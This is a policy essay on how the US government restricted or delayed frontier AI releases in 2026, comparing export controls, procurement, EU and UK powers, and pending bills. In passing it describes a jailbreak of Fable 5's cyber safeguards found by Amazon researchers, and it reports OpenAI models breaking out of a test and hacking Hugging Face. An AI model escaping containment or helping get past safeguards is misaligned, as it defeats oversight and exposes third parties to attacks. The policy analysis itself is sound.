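Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the department might try to control:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, fit the law best. But customers of an online service never receive them, so this would mainly affect the company's foreign staff.
- Dangerous answers, such as attack code, might count as information needed to develop or use hacking tools that are already under export control.
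- Any use of the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, because using software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the problem with the third. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The government could reply that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program isn't an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

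The department's past advice also suggests that it lacks the power to control remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department that power. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the department didn't already have it, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

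| Power | What the government can do | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a technology | For foreigners, if using a model counts as an export; not directly for Americans |
| Procurement | Refuse to buy from a company or exclude it from contracts | No, but the threat of lost business can be persuasive |
| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first, pay for production and collect information from industry | Probably not |
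| Emergency economic powers | Restrict dealings that involve foreign interests | Probably not |

In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to test their models. Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier reviewed the main parts of the Act and found no good basis even for making a company hand over a model. Stopping a release would stretch the Act further. The government's emergency economic powers are limited by an exemption for "informational materials", which may cover a model and its answers.

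A government can use procurement to hurt a company without keeping its model from anyone else. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which shut it out of military contracts, but Anthropic went on to launch Mythos Preview and sell other models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

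On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) was among the first to report the letter.

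A power over exports thus took two products off the American market. The same letter could have a much smaller effect on a company that can verify its customers' nationality, because that company might be able to keep serving Americans.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual support, but finds no precedent for using it against all foreigners. That ground also doesn't seem to justify banning users with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian law firm.

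The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon took its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

Anthropic and the administration gave very different accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it could make a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

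Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. That makes Amazon's concern look more reasonable than the first statement did. But Anthropic also found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the ban did little to keep this ability from attackers. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself during a dispute about its own product, and the letter gave no technical details to compare them with.

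According to DiMolfetta, the ban also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA, including the red teams that look for flaws in American systems. TechSpot reports that the ban cut off the other Five Eyes countries without warning and locked AISI out of models it was evaluating.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the ban on Mythos 5. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. That left a court with less reason to decide whether the ban was legal.

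By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, along with dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. It said these promises partly continued earlier work, but with two of its models off the market, it was in a weak position to refuse.

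No public evidence shows that a finding by the NSA or CISA led to the ban. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order's classified testing process could not have been running yet. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's assessment may have helped end the ban, but neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department has confirmed that.

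### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick signed the exemptions, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only a small group of customers. OpenAI said it had shown the government what the model could do, and that the government had then asked for a limited release.

Accounts differ slightly on who chose the customers. OpenAI's announcement says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part, while Roytburg and Nolan (2026) and O'Brien (2026) report that the government had to clear each customer first. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news".

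On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The limited release had lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI said testing would continue during the limited release, but no agency has published a finding explaining why the government asked for the delay or agreed to end it.

This case had no legal order for a court to review. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. By mid-July, two people familiar with the matter said the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official replied that it doesn't provide approvals for companies' releases. Both descriptions could be accurate if the government only makes requests but companies feel unable to refuse.

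### The models the administration reportedly rejected

Jim VandeHei made the broadest claim in his Axios article of 6 December on the NSA and encryption. He wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models".

VandeHei doesn't name the models, date the decisions or cite a source for that sentence. "Pulled back" could describe Fable 5, Mythos 5 and perhaps GPT-5.6, in which case it adds little. "Rejected" would be new, because the June order lets companies ask the government about a model but doesn't let the government reject one. The word might mean that officials privately asked a company to wait or to change its model.

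*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that reproduces the article, overstates the claim by summarising it as the NSA rejecting the models. VandeHei wrote "the administration", which could be the White House or the Commerce Department, acting with or without the NSA's advice.

| Case | Basis | Evidence | Known role of government test findings |
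|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export control letter | The letter and Anthropic's statements | None in the decision to act; CAISI tested the safeguards before the ban ended |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Government request | OpenAI's statement and news reports | None published |
| "Several models", dates unknown | Unknown | One Axios article, with no source for the claim | The NSA reportedly examines and sometimes slows models |

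### Is this licensing without rules?

Many critics say the United States now has a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the ban, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret framework together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It gives the hypothetical example of officials granting one political party early access to a model before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under a secret process, outsiders might never find out if it did.

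The centre accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the release and without an agreed threshold. Customers had already built the models into their work. The letter didn't specify what would have been safe enough, so companies couldn't learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

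The case for acting first and writing rules later is that nobody had a better tool. New models arrive every few weeks and Congress has passed no law on releasing them, so officials who found a serious danger could hardly wait for legislation. Sacks presented the ban as a reluctant last resort, and a senior official praised Lutnick to Axios for "fixing a problem". VandeHei compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, but thought the government's approach to the encryption findings looked smart and proactive.

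That argument is strongest when the danger is clear and the government treats companies alike. In June, Anthropic disputed the danger, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the ban as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. This doesn't show that Lutnick acted out of spite, but a published standard would have made spite easier to rule out.

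Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks proportionate remedies for problems it finds. In the Fable 5 case, for example, officials could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, or limited the model's cybersecurity functions while leaving the rest available. Anthropic needed about two weeks to resolve the matter, and most customers were not using the model for cybersecurity.

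Free-market critics fear that even a voluntary scheme won't stay voluntary. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) uses China as a warning. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring platforms to register their algorithms. It added security assessments for public AI services in 2023, and regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics as well as its safety. Loesel expects any American sign-off to attract similar demands, but accepts CAISI's voluntary tests. Christopher Koopman goes further and objects to the "covered" label even in a voluntary programme.

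China's system was compulsory from the start, so the comparison is weaker for tests that companies can really decline. But the events of June make it hard for companies to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would have gaps if major developers stayed out. For the largest American companies, the more likely problem now seems to be that they can't freely refuse, since few would risk being the one that did.

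### The powers of the European Union and Britain

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law that expressly covers the release of general-purpose models, the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

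The Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a model before release. Its advantage over the American approach is that companies can read the rules in advance and challenge the Commission's decisions in court. It also gives the Commission a legal way to get access to a model if a company won't cooperate. That would have been useful in the spring, when the EU spent nearly two months negotiating for access to Mythos Preview.

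These powers apply only within the EU. The Commission can keep an American model off the European market, but it can't stop a criminal elsewhere from using that model against a European hospital. The American order in June, by contrast, removed two models worldwide.

Britain relies on companies to cooperate. AISI can't make a company share a model or delay its release. It can tell the company about a dangerous result and publish that result, which puts some pressure on a company that wants to look responsible. If the company released the model anyway, the NCSC could only help British organisations prepare.

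### The bills in Congress

As of 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block a dangerous model, but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What distinguishes it | Status |
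|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some harm their models cause | Draft |

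The MONITOR Act comes closest to a true licensing system. Under it, Anthropic would have needed approval before 9 June, so the argument about Fable 5's safeguards would have happened before the public had the model. But the regulator would have had to decide a technical question that Anthropic and the administration couldn't agree on, and a mistake in either direction would have serious consequences.

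Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, after developers had released many more generations of models.

Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would partly reverse the June order, which let the NSA's director decide which models count as covered. A statute could still require the regulator to consult the NSA. The statute would also need to specify what happens when the evidence is classified, because a company can't properly challenge a decision in court if nobody on its side is allowed to see the test.

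Lawmakers have also proposed several narrower bills. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an AI Kill Switch Act in August, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) presents the bill mainly as protection against models that escape control, which is a different danger from criminals misusing a model that works as intended. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether Commerce can restrict foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet, but it wouldn't set a standard for when a model is too dangerous.

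### What a delay achieves when open-weight models follow

A government can delay a closed model because one company controls access to it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has that control. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. R Street, a free-market think tank, is more doubtful because officials enforce these controls by tracking physical goods, and software can be copied.

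The US government would have to act before an American open-weight model is published, and *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings have left it little legal room to do so. The government has no comparable power over the developers of Chinese models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) concludes that the United States can't stop frontier AI from spreading through these models.

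Holding back a closed model can therefore delay public access to its abilities only for a limited time. In AISI's July comparison, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to trusted partners at once and holds back the public version until March. An open-weight model with the same abilities might arrive between May and August. The partners would have at least four months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download an equivalent, but they would have had those months even if the company had released the model publicly in January.

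The delay itself prevents only the attacks that people would have carried out in January and February by getting past the public version's safeguards. That could prevent a lot of harm if the safeguards were weak. If they were strong, the release of the open-weight model would be more dangerous than the release of the public version, because users can often remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

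A delay might also slow the open-weight developers, because some reportedly train on answers from American models and would have to wait for access too. But a developer that relied mainly on its own research would lose little time, so the gap after the public release would be shorter.

A two-month delay helps defenders such as water companies and hospitals if they get patches in that time, but it does little for organisations that can't install them. Defenders also need to keep their access to the model while everyone else waits. In June the government's order instead took Mythos 5 away from the NSA's red teams and the Glasswing partners, while Kimi K2.7 and the other models that could reproduce Amazon's findings stayed available.
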